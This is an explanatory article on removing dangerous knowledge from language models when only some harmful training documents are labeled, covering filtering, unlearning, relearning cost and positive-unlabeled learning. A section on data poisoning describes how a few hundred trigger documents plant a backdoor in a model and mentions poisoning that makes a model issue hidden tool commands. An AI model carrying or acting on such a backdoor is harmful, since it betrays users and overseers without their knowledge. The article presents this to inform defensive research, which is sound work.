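# Removing dangerous knowledge from AI models when only some of the harmful training data is labeled

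## What does it mean to remove dangerous knowledge with incomplete labels?

Developers train a large language model to predict each next word in a very large collection of documents, and the model absorbs much of what those documents contain. This includes grammar, history, programming and, if the documents cover them, the biology of dangerous pathogens or methods of computer intrusion. Removing dangerous knowledge means producing a model that lacks the harmful material but keeps the rest. To do that, a developer has to label the harmful documents, and in practice nobody can label all of them. The question is how well removal works when some of the harmful text is unlabeled.

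*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model works through the whole collection of training texts. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a low loss on medical articles suggests that the model knows medicine. A model is made up of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, often billions of them. The *gradient* describes how a slight change to each parameter would change the loss, and training uses it to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of training after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

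### Where developers can intervene

Developers can filter the data before pretraining by finding harmful documents and leaving them out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls this one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, the main attraction is that fine-tuning can often undo later protections with little computation, while undoing a strict filter often takes significantly more. Filtering is not a permanent barrier, however. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that withholding data delays a capability and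 that models regain it easily once the data return. Not all developers who filter are targeting dangerous knowledge. The filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers sexual content and personal data, with detection tailored to individual harms left for future training runs.

Developers can pretrain a model on harmful text but confine what it learns from that text to a small part of the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small group of parameters for this purpose. For each document labeled harmful, they compute the gradient as usual, then set it to zero outside the reserved group so that only the reserved parameters change. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the knowledge stored there.

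After pretraining, developers can try to make the model forget harmful knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. One simple method, which *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) lists among the standard ones, reverses normal training by adjusting the parameters to increase the loss on the harmful text. Some versions also keep the loss low on text the model should still know.

All of these methods need labels, and an unlabeled harmful document causes a different problem in each. Filtering leaves it in the corpus, so the model trains on it like any other document. Confinement lets it change every parameter, including those the developer means to keep. Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned from the document, and is applied only to the labeled documents. Whether its effect extends to the unlabeled ones has to be tested.

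Researchers mostly study these questions with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, and biology from one trained on Wikipedia. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. With a stand-in like Spanish, the experimenter also knows the true label of every document and can hide as many labels as needed.

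### Counting what the labels catch

Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 harmful ones. A labeling system flags 7,500 documents, of which 6,000 really are harmful.

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 1,500 | 988,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 7,500 | 992,500 | 1,000,000 |

The *harmful data* are all 10,000 documents that teach the unwanted knowledge. The 6,000 that the system caught are the *labeled harmful set*, which many papers call the forget set. The other 4,000 are the *missed harmful data*, which some papers call undiscovered. The 990,000 harmless documents are the *retain data*, which teach knowledge the model should keep.

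*Label recall* is the share of harmful documents that are flagged, here 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. *Label precision* is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, here 6,000 out of 7,500, or 80%. When precision is low, filtering also deletes harmless documents and the model loses useful knowledge, while low recall leaves dangerous knowledge in. If the developer deletes everything flagged, harmful documents fall from 1% of the data to about 0.4%. The *residual share*, the density of harmful data after filtering as a fraction of its original density, is therefore about 40%.

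Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system identifies harmful documents. The system in the table classifies 99.45% of the documents correctly but misses 40% of the harmful ones. A system that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, because only 1% of the documents are harmful.

### Why the labels are incomplete

The most obvious reason labels are incomplete is that training corpora are too large for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of a pretraining corpus of 409,935,485 documents. At one minute per document, reading it would take a person about 3,400 working years. Developers therefore rely on automatic tools. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In one test, the list caught 98% of the harmful documents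 (its recall), but only 44% of what it flagged was harmful (its precision). (Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to a classifier, a model trained to sort documents, but they belong to the keyword list.) Flagging more documents usually raises recall but lowers precision, so developers lose more useful text.

Simple labeling tools also miss context. Rathi and Radford give the example of the word "virus", which may belong to virology or computer security depending on the words around it. A keyword list cannot distinguish these meanings, and it misses passages that explain a dangerous procedure in everyday language.

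The unit of labeling also matters, because most filters judge whole documents, while harmful material may take up only a few sentences of an otherwise innocent one. For example, Rathi and Radford labeled an article on hydroponic farming that briefly discusses pathogens and foodborne illness. A developer who labels by document must either discard the whole article or keep that passage. A model can learn from many short passages like this. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned basic French from scraps of French inside English documents.

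Experts disagree about what counts as harmful. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to rate the misuse risk of up to four student projects each. On two projects, the ratings spanned four points of a five-point scale. The projects were deliberately borderline, so ratings would presumably vary less on a random sample of research. The reviewers' estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be turned to serious harm ranged from 3% to 100%. In computer security, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, had three experts score how close a demonstration of a software flaw would bring an attacker to a working attack. Two experts gave the same score on a four-level scale in 52.5% of comparisons. They agreed on whether the demonstration was safe or risky in 82.4%,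 so in more than one comparison in six, a yes-or-no label would depend on which expert the developer asked.

A good rubric seems to help a lot. In *BioDisclose* (2026), annotators graded how much restricted biomedical detail a model's answers revealed, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.932 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). But an automatic grader using the same rubric missed about 9% of the answers that people had placed above the main threshold. Its most consequential errors were close to that threshold, where an answer may be full of advanced terminology without giving any real help. These studies are only indirect evidence, because none of them had people label training documents. They do suggest that the figure of 10,000 in the table is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a definition, as does label recall.

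### Missing at random and missing systematically

Two developers can both have a label recall of 60% and be in very different positions.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 harmful documents are labeled, chosen at random. The unlabeled documents then resemble the labeled ones, because roughly the same share of every subtopic and writing style is missing labels. A classifier trained on the labeled set therefore has a fair chance of recognising the rest. Statisticians call this condition "selected completely at random", and much of the theory of learning from partial labels assumes it.

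Suppose the other developer has labels for all 6,000 harmful scientific papers but for none of the 4,000 harmful lecture transcripts and forum posts. The labeled documents are then not representative of the unlabeled harmful ones. A classifier trained on them may learn to detect scientific prose rather than harmful content. Filtering would remove the knowledge that only the papers teach, but anything taught in the transcripts and posts would remain in the training data.

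The random case can arise in practice if developers thoroughly inspect a random sample of the training data, because the bad examples they find are then a random sample of all the bad examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) assume this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a study of image models trained on partly corrupted data. But this method requires a lot of reading when bad examples are rare. At the 1% density in the table, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents finds about 100 harmful ones, and would have to read about 600,000 to find 6,000. Real densities are probably lower still. Shilov and colleagues think even the roughly 4% density in their Wikipedia experiment is higher than developers would encounter.

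Large labeled sets therefore tend to come from convenient sources, which makes them systematically unrepresentative. The expert-labeled examples behind the filter of O'Brien and colleagues were almost all scientific papers, and the researchers warn that relevant knowledge could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. To widen the range, they had one language model rewrite papers in those forms and another label about 75,000 web pages. They measured a recall of 98%, but the web pages in the test had all been flagged by the keyword list, so a harmful page that the list overlooked could not count as a miss. The figure is good evidence of recall on scientific papers and their rewrites, but very little evidence of recall on the open web.

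Researchers can easily introduce other selection effects without noticing. Shilov and colleagues labeled each Wikipedia article with only its highest-scoring topic, so the biology in a medicine article always went unlabeled. *Suppression* methods, which train the model against harmful text during pretraining, also need a labeled set. *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, draws that set from the documents its classifier scored highest. These are presumably the most typical medical texts, and the paper leaves open how well the method works when the classifier misses whole subdomains.

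### How this differs from deleting personal data

Researchers first developed unlearning to protect privacy. Laws in some places give people a right to have their data erased, and they wanted to honour such requests without training a new model each time. Each request identifies the data to forget, so the labels are complete. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) divides all the training data into what the model should forget and what it should remember. The standard of success is also clear. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) calls unlearning exact if the resulting models follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch without the deleted records.

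With the numbers in the table, a developer who retrains from scratch without the 6,000 labeled documents meets that standard perfectly, but the new model still learns from the 4,000 that nobody labeled. This is a serious problem for dangerous knowledge, because the aim is to remove a capability, whichever documents teach it. It would not be a failure for privacy, because the people concerned asked only for the removal of their own records, and it does not matter if other records teach the model the same things.

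Goel and colleagues call the task of repairing a model from partly identified bad data corrective unlearning, and they distinguish it from privacy deletion. Privacy deletion is mainly a computational problem, because retraining without the deleted records is known to be the right answer and researchers are looking for a way to get the same result with less computation. When labels are incomplete, retraining without the labeled examples is no longer the right answer. The problem becomes partly statistical, because the developer has to infer something about the bad examples nobody has found. Some privacy research also deals with missing data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia and Nguyen, 2026) considers an organisation that has already erased the records and must make its model unlearn them without a copy, but that organisation once knew exactly which records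 they were.

### Graceful degradation

Since label recall will fall short of 100%, a removal method has to be judged by how much capability remains after removal as recall falls. A graph of remaining capability against label recall shows this, with recall falling from 100% on the left to zero on the right. The curve starts at the capability of a model trained without any of the harmful documents, the *perfect-label baseline*, and ends at the capability of an untreated model.

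The curve may be a gradual slope, with a little of the capability back at 95% recall and a little more at 90%. A method with this curve degrades gracefully, because no small loss of labels makes a large difference. The curve may instead have a cliff, where removal looks complete at 100% recall but most of the capability has returned at 98%. Shilov and colleagues saw roughly this contrast in the experiment with Spanish stories. Filtering lost much of its effect once even a few Spanish stories escaped it, while methods that confined the knowledge declined more slowly.

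The shape of the curve matters because developers can only estimate their recall, and the estimate may be several points off. If removal declines gradually as recall falls, an error of that size loses several points' worth of removal, but near a sudden drop it can lose nearly all of it, and the developer may have no warning. A sudden drop is less worrying if it happens only at low recall. For example, a method that works until recall falls to 30% and then fails would suit a developer who is confident of having labeled at least half the harmful data.

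A single curve also doesn't show which labels are missing. When an experimenter hides labels at random, every subtopic loses about the same share, and the curve shows how well the method handles that case. A developer's classifier could have the same 60% recall but miss every lecture transcript. The filtered model might then be about as capable as an unfiltered one on material found only in the lectures.

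## How much capability does missed harmful data give back?

A model trained on filtered data can still learn a harmful skill from harmful documents that the filter missed and from harmless text related to that skill. Marosi and Antal measured how much each source contributes and found a formula that combines the two contributions. They used harmless stand-ins for harmful skills, mainly a rule of chess, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

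### A formula for partial removal

In the main experiment, models learned from chess games written out as lists of moves, and the skill to withhold was getting the king out of check. Each move was one *token*, the unit that a language model predicts (in ordinary text, a word or a piece of a word). Marosi and Antal left the model's predictions of some of the moves that answered a check out of the training loss. Those moves stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. This procedure, *target thinning*, keeps a fraction f of the skill's examples as prediction targets, so f corresponds to the residual share.

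They compared models at the same *background loss*, L, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill. Background loss falls as a model improves in general, so comparing models at equal L separates the effect of the missing examples from the effect of general progress. The measure of skill was the odds of a legal escape: the probability that the model gives to legal replies, divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. The formula is

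odds(L, f) = f · odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) · odds(L, 0)

where odds(L, 1) belongs to a model trained on all the skill's examples and odds(L, 0) to a model trained on none of them. Keeping a tenth of the examples therefore moves the odds a tenth of the way from the untaught model to the fully taught one.

The argument for the straight line assumes that a prediction is a weighted average of what followed in similar situations during training. The skill's own examples have weight f in that average, and the rest of the corpus has a fixed weight. If the skill's examples never contain a wrong answer, the weight on wrong answers comes entirely from the rest of the corpus and does not change with f. The weight on right answers grows in proportion to f, and so do the odds of a right answer. The argument also assumes that thinning does not change which situations the model treats as similar.

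The same relation is easier to use in *logits*, the natural logarithms of odds. Relative to a fully taught model, thinning shifts the logit by

ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

The *corpus support*, τ, measures how much the rest of the corpus contributes to a skill relative to the skill's own examples. A τ of 0.15 means that the rest of the corpus contributes about 15% as much as those examples. Comparing an untaught model with a fully taught one gives τ directly, without any fitting to partly taught models.

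In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats. The table shows the formula's results for both values of τ, for a position where a fully taught model would give the right answers a 95% probability.

| Residual share f | Shift, τ = 0.15 | Probability, τ = 0.15 | Shift, τ = 0.015 | Probability, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 95% | 0 | 95% |
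| 10% | −1.53 | 81% | −2.18 | 68% |
| 2% | −1.91 | 74% | −3.37 | 40% |
| 0% | −2.04 | 71% | −4.21 | 22% |

Cutting the residual share from 10% to 2% lowers the probability by 7 points in the less trained model and by about 28 points in the better trained one, so the last points of recall matter more as models improve. Compared with perfect labels, missing a tenth of the harmful data restores about a quarter of the lost logits when τ is 0.15, and nearly half when τ is 0.015. In this formula, removal becomes less effective gradually as more harmful data is missed, but the decline near full recall is steeper for better trained models. Once f is well below τ, finding more harmful documents achieves little, because the rest of the corpus already supplies most of what the model knows of the skill.

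A model's shift can grow with training even as the model gets better at the withheld skill. Over the same stretch of training, the untaught chess model's odds grew by half while the fully taught model's odds grew fivefold, so the gap between them widened. At a given background loss, τ showed no trend with model size, but larger models usually reach a lower background loss. Marosi and Antal think this explains Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text works better in larger models.

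The shifts in the table apply to a single test position. An overall score pools many positions, and at some of them the model's probability is already so close to 0 or 1 that a shift barely changes it. In the chess models, small shifts in the pooled score were 0.55 to 0.67 times as large as the shift at each position. For example, 64-million-parameter models that kept 10% of the examples scored 1.32 logits below a fully taught model, and those that kept 1% scored 2.12 logits below it.

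The formula is very accurate for chess. The typical error was 0.039 logits across 15 models of 9.7 million parameters and 0.089 logits for the 64-million-parameter models, which included one that kept only 1% of the examples. Leaving out τ raised these errors to 0.92 and 1.59. Marosi and Antal also tested the formula on 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text, which had to recall the capitals of countries after training on 30% of the relevant targets. The error was 0.14 logits, less than half the difference between two repeats of the experiment. But 30% was the only fraction they tried at that size, and a developer would hope to leave in a much smaller share of the harmful data.

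The formula was less accurate on six further skills in small models. These came from web text, the board game Othello, SMILES (a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters) and Dyck languages (sequences of nested brackets). With no fitted parameters, it missed by 0.26 logits for subject–verb agreement, 0.71 for an Othello rule about passing, 0.80 for closing rings in molecules and 1.71 for matching brackets. For skills that the rest of the corpus did not teach at all, the few examples left in the thinned training data restored less capability than the formula predicted. For two skills, they restored more. Fitting two parameters for each skill reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits. The formula's general shape seems to hold widely, but the exact numbers would have to be measured for each new skill.

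Developers can get some of those measurements from small models. In chess models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping 10% of the examples delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats of background loss, and the delay hardly changed with size. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the delays of six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 nats. A developer could in principle do the same with a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge before paying for a full training run.

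### From label recall to residual share

A developer estimates recall, and the formula needs the residual share. Suppose that harmful documents make up a share p of the text and the filter discards each of them with probability γ, the label recall. New documents from the same source, put through the same filter, take the place of the discarded ones. Of the original text, p(1 − γ) is harmful and survives, and 1 − p is harmless and survives, which adds up to 1 − pγ. The density of harmful text has gone from p to p(1 − γ)/(1 − pγ), and the residual share is

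f = (1 − γ) / (1 − pγ)

When harmful text is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and f is about 1 − γ. At a density of 1%, a recall of 90% leaves a residual share of 10.1%, and at 4% it leaves 10.4%. When harmful text is common the filter achieves much less. In the chess data, games that contain a check account for 94.2% of all moves, so a filter that catches 90% of these games leaves a residual share of 66%. Almost every replacement game contains a check too. Getting down to 10% would take a recall of 99.4%. (The p in the formula is a share of text. By number, 9.1% of the games have no check, but they are short and hold only 5.8% of the moves.)

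Chess is an extreme case, but real corpora may have the same problem in a milder form. If a piece of dangerous knowledge is scattered in single sentences across many ordinary documents, and the developer labels whole documents, then p is much higher than one would expect from the amount of harmful text, and the same recall leaves a larger residual share.

Removing whole chess games delayed the skill somewhat less than thinning targets did. The delay was 87% as large at a residual share of 10%, and 78% as large at 3%. Predictions based on thinning may therefore slightly overstate how well a document filter works.

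A more serious limitation is that the formula treats the missed data as a random sample of the harmful data. One of Marosi and Antal's experiments shows what can happen when it isn't. They took a small model trained only on games without a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to a knight's check, which a player cannot block by putting another piece in the way. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% on new knight checks. On positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after training on the same number of ordinary moves. Each kind of example had only one run, so the numbers are rough. Still, they suggest that if a filter misses an entire subtopic, the model may regain nearly all of its capability in that subtopic and little in neighbouring ones, even when the average residual share is low.

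### What a model learns with no examples at all

Even perfect recall leaves some capability, because τ is greater than zero. To measure what remained, Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games without any checks, then had them rank the legal replies to the first check of a new game. The models ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully taught models. Picking a legal reply at random would match the human's move 29% of the time.

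The ranking covers only legal replies, so it understates what filtering achieved. The untaught models gave legal moves a total probability of only 45% to 52%, compared with 85% to 91% for fully taught models. A related model, whose training text included checks but which never learned to predict the replies, gave about half the probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. These models had learned from ordinary play what a good move looks like, but they had not learned the rule that a check must be answered. For dangerous knowledge, the comparable result would be a model with sound general biology that lacks some specific steps. How reassuring that is depends on how easily a user can supply the missing steps.

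The rest of the corpus helps less with some skills. For example, a SMILES model that had never learned to close rings assigned the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.0004.

Related material supports a capability more than other material does. When Marosi and Antal also removed training on other positions in which a move could expose the king, the corpus support for answering checks fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the share removed. A developer could therefore lower the floor by also filtering neighbouring subjects, but the model would lose more of its useful knowledge.

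### How cheaply the capability returns

Missed data also affects how easily someone can restore the capability later. Marosi and Antal took models that had never been taught the skill, trained them on the withheld examples, and counted the tokens they needed to reach a set level. The most advanced chess models needed less than 0.8% of the tokens a new model of the same size would need from scratch. The figure rises to 3.1% to 7.5% if it includes a short warm-up phase that contained none of the withheld examples.

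Some of this saving could come simply from starting with a competent model. To check, Marosi and Antal taught the same models a scrambled version of the rule, which is equally hard to learn from scratch but is unrelated to real chess. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the true rule. Training on ordinary chess had evidently prepared them for this skill in particular.

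Relearning also takes less training as the model improves. The amount needed depends on how far a normally trained model with the same background loss would exceed the set level. Each additional logit of that margin cut the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold in SMILES. At 7 billion parameters, models that had never been trained to state capitals needed 15% to 22% of the tokens required to learn from scratch when the examples were added back a little under halfway through training, and only 1.1% to 1.8% at the end. Low test scores barely predict how much training relearning will take. Among models with almost no measurable skill, the score correctly predicted which of two models would need less only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

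The experiment closest to a real filter used Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal filtered Rust documents down to 3% of their usual share in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When training continued on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, or 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. It closed three quarters after 3.4% and nine tenths after 13%. These percentages somewhat understate how much Rust the filtered model needed, because it had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust that got past the filter. Counting those, when half the gap had closed it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had needed for the same accuracy.

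Practical ability came back more slowly than vocabulary. At the start of the extra training, 18% of the model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 126 million tokens, long after most of the vocabulary gap had closed, only 20% compiled. After 500 million tokens, 37% did, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. So the 2.1% figure doesn't measure how much training it takes to restore a usable skill. The 500 million tokens were equal to about 13% of the model's earlier training data, a good deal more than a casual fine-tuning run would use.

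Harmful data that the filter misses also reduces the training needed to restore the removed skill. Small chess models trained with 3% of the skill's examples left in needed a quarter as much training to reach the set level as models trained with none. Only two models with 3% left in were tested, but the difference was much larger than chance would explain. If a developer misses 3% of the harmful data, the model therefore has more of the harmful capability at release, and an attacker needs less data to restore the rest.

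Even so, withholding a skill kept it out more durably than removing it afterwards. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to answer checks and removed the skill in four ways, including two kinds of unlearning. Starting from the same skill level, models that had never learned it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had lost it. The ratio was 4 to 11 in SMILES. In web text it was only 0.8 to 2.7, so withholding had little or no advantage there, perhaps because the removal methods had not reduced the skill as much. Removal was especially fragile in models unlearned by raising the loss on the skill. Twelve steps of further chess training, with no examples of the skill, restored most of it, while the never-taught models barely changed.

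### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

These results suggest that a very small residue of harmful data does little harm, but a well-known result on data poisoning seems to point the other way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016%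 of the largest model's. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

If dangerous knowledge worked in the same way, filtering would be close to hopeless. In a corpus of 410 million documents, the size that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, a filter with 99.9% recall would miss about 4,100 harmful documents if 1% of the corpus were harmful. Getting below 250 would take about 99.994% recall, and a larger corpus would need even higher recall. By Marosi and Antal's formula, though, 99.9% recall is almost as good as perfect, because the missed documents give back less than 0.07 logits even with τ at 0.015.

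The main reason to expect a difference is that all 250 poisoned documents teach the same thing. Souly and colleagues found that packing more poisoned examples into each training step made each example less effective, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the poison to learn the behaviour. If that is right, the poisoned documents repeat one lesson about 250 times, while 250 missed documents about a broad field may cover hundreds of facts and techniques only once or twice each.

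The trigger phrase is also practically absent from clean data, so adding more clean data does not weaken the link the model learns between the phrase and what follows it. A question about chess or biology, however, resembles a lot of other text, and training on that text also influences the model's prediction. It makes sense that the share of harmful data would matter in such cases.

Experiments on factual knowledge mostly support this distinction. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data a controlled number of times. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted text less well than one trained on 100 billion, so dilution did help here. Models that memorized inserted test questions rarely got better at unseen questions of the same kind, which suggests that a few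 scattered examples do not teach a skill. However, larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found an even stronger dependence on share. They trained models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies and counted how many of the biographical facts the models could recall. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Repetition did not make up for a low share. At 20%, a smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Their explanation is that training uses a model's limited capacity where it reduces the overall loss most. Hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts take up far more capacity than a single trigger.

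A threshold like this would help a developer, since missed data below it would teach a model almost nothing. But the threshold falls as models grow, so an amount that looks harmless in a small trial model might be enough to teach a large one. A threshold is also hard to reconcile with the smooth curves of Marosi and Antal. Their chess models presumably had capacity for one more rule, and the rest of the corpus helped them learn it in a way that it cannot help with invented birthdays. In existing models, recall seems to vary smoothly with how much has been written about a topic. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. In the middle of the range, a topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher, and among the Llama models a tenfold increase in parameters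 added about 0.22. This is only a correlation, and the number of publications is a rough proxy for what was in the training data. If it holds for filtered data, though, removing 90% of the documents on a topic would reduce a model's factual recall less than a developer might hope.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned examples than simple ones. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviours. Fine-tuning experiments also show that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number varies. *SilentCall* (2026) needed roughly 750 to 1,000 to make a model issue hidden commands to its software tools.

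Dangerous knowledge probably includes both kinds of material. General competence in virology is spread over thousands of documents, so a few hundred that the filter misses should add little to it. A particular procedure may be a single text copied across many websites, which looks much more like a backdoor. Wei and colleagues found that after training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail almost perfectly when given the rest of the text. A filter that misses one widely copied document could therefore have excellent recall and still leave that procedure in the model.

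## What can positive-unlabeled learning tell from partial labels?

A developer who has labeled some of the harmful documents in a corpus will want to find the others and know how many there are. *Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* addresses both problems by training a classifier on known positives, here the labeled harmful documents, and a pool of unlabeled examples that contains both positives and negatives. It works well if the labeled documents are a random sample of the harmful ones. If they aren't, it can seriously underestimate how many harmful documents are unlabeled.

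PU learning also assumes that every labeled document is harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 documents, reviewers would first have to check the 7,500 flagged documents and remove the labels from the 1,500 harmless ones, which would take about 125 hours at one minute per document. That leaves 6,000 correct labels and 994,000 unlabeled documents, 4,000 of them harmful.

### Correcting a classifier's scores

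The simplest approach is to train a classifier to distinguish labeled documents from unlabeled ones. This counts 4,000 harmful documents as harmless, so the scores come out too low. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that they are all too low by the same factor under the condition they named "selected completely at random" (SCAR). The factor, c, is the label recall. For a document with text x,

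p(labeled | x) = c · p(harmful | x)

The proof starts from the fact that only harmful documents have labels. The probability that a document has a label is therefore the probability that it is harmful, multiplied by the probability that a harmful document like it has a label. Under SCAR, the second probability is c for every document.

With a recall of 60%, a score of 0.3 therefore means a 50% chance that the document is harmful, so the sensible cut-off is 0.3, not 0.5. If the developer already knows that the document has no label, the chance drops to 29%, because the missing label is some evidence that the document is harmless. The ranking of documents doesn't depend on c, so a developer who only wants a list for reviewers to work through, most suspicious first, can use the uncorrected scores.

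To estimate c, Elkan and Noto hold back some labeled documents from training, score them with the trained classifier and average the scores. If a document is certain to be harmful, p(harmful | x) is 1 and its score should equal c. In a demonstration with artificial data, 20 held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.193, against a true value of 0.2. Dividing the number of labeled documents by c gives the total number of harmful ones, here 6,000 / 0.6 = 10,000.

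The words "certain to be harmful" depend on an unstated assumption that the two classes are *separable*. The held-out documents are all harmful, but any document that looks the same to the classifier must be harmful too. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call this assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. When the classes overlap, the average score is c multiplied by the average of p(harmful | x) over the harmful documents. If that average is 0.8, a true recall of 60% looks like 48%, and the developer errs on the side of caution, concluding that there are 12,500 harmful documents instead of 10,000.

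Elkan and Noto also considered estimating c as the highest score in the sample, because no correct score can exceed c. This method needs only a few unmistakably harmful documents, so the classes may overlap elsewhere. They preferred the average because a maximum depends on a single document and is much noisier.

### Training without harmless examples

A second approach puts the correction into the training loss. Let g be the classifier, ℓ(g, +) its loss on a document when the right answer is "harmful", and ℓ(g, −) its loss when the right answer is "harmless". The *class prior*, π, is the share of harmful documents. With complete labels, the expected loss, or *risk*, would be

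R = π · E_P[ℓ(g, +)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(g, −)]

where E_P is an average over harmful documents and E_N an average over harmless ones. The labeled documents provide an estimate of the first term, but the developer has no labeled harmless documents for the second. The unlabeled pool fills the gap. If the pool is a random sample of the whole corpus, a share π of it is harmful, so the average over the pool is

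E_U[ℓ(g, −)] = π · E_P[ℓ(g, −)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(g, −)]

Solving this for the harmless term and substituting it into the risk gives

R = π · E_P[ℓ(g, +)] + E_U[ℓ(g, −)] − π · E_P[ℓ(g, −)]

The developer can now estimate every term. The formula treats the whole pool as harmless, then subtracts the loss that this wrongly adds for the harmful documents in the pool. The size of that correction is estimated from the labeled documents, so they have to be representative of all harmful documents, and SCAR is again essential.

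The idea goes back to *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama. Their version required a loss for which ℓ(g, +) and ℓ(g, −) always sum to 1, which is awkward to minimize. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) removed that restriction by using different loss functions for the positive and unlabeled examples.

The estimate of R is *unbiased*, meaning that for any fixed classifier it is right on average. But training searches for the classifier with the lowest estimate, and a neural network can reach a very low one by memorizing the labeled documents. It gives those documents very high scores and everything else in the pool, including the missed harmful documents, very low ones. The first two terms are then close to zero. The third term, which the formula subtracts, is the loss for calling the labeled documents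 harmless, and it is large because their scores are so high. The estimated risk therefore falls below zero, even though the true risk is an average of non-negative losses and can't be negative. If the loss is unbounded, the estimate can fall without limit. The resulting classifier recognizes the labeled documents but has learned little about what makes a document harmful.

Kiryo and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small network to recognize even handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. The training risk went negative. The network's error on new images was at first lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 150 labeled images, but ended up higher.

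Their solution relies on the fact that the last two terms together estimate the loss on harmless documents, which can't be negative. The *non-negative* estimator puts a floor under them:

R = π · E_P[ℓ(g, +)] + max{0, E_U[ℓ(g, −)] − π · E_P[ℓ(g, −)]}

Training proceeds in small batches. When the difference in a batch is negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, undoing some of the memorization. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. In tests on four datasets with 1,000 labeled positives each, the unbiased version overfitted on all four, while the non-negative version did not overfit on any. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) later replaced the maximum with an absolute value, which is simpler and about as accurate or slightly more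 so.

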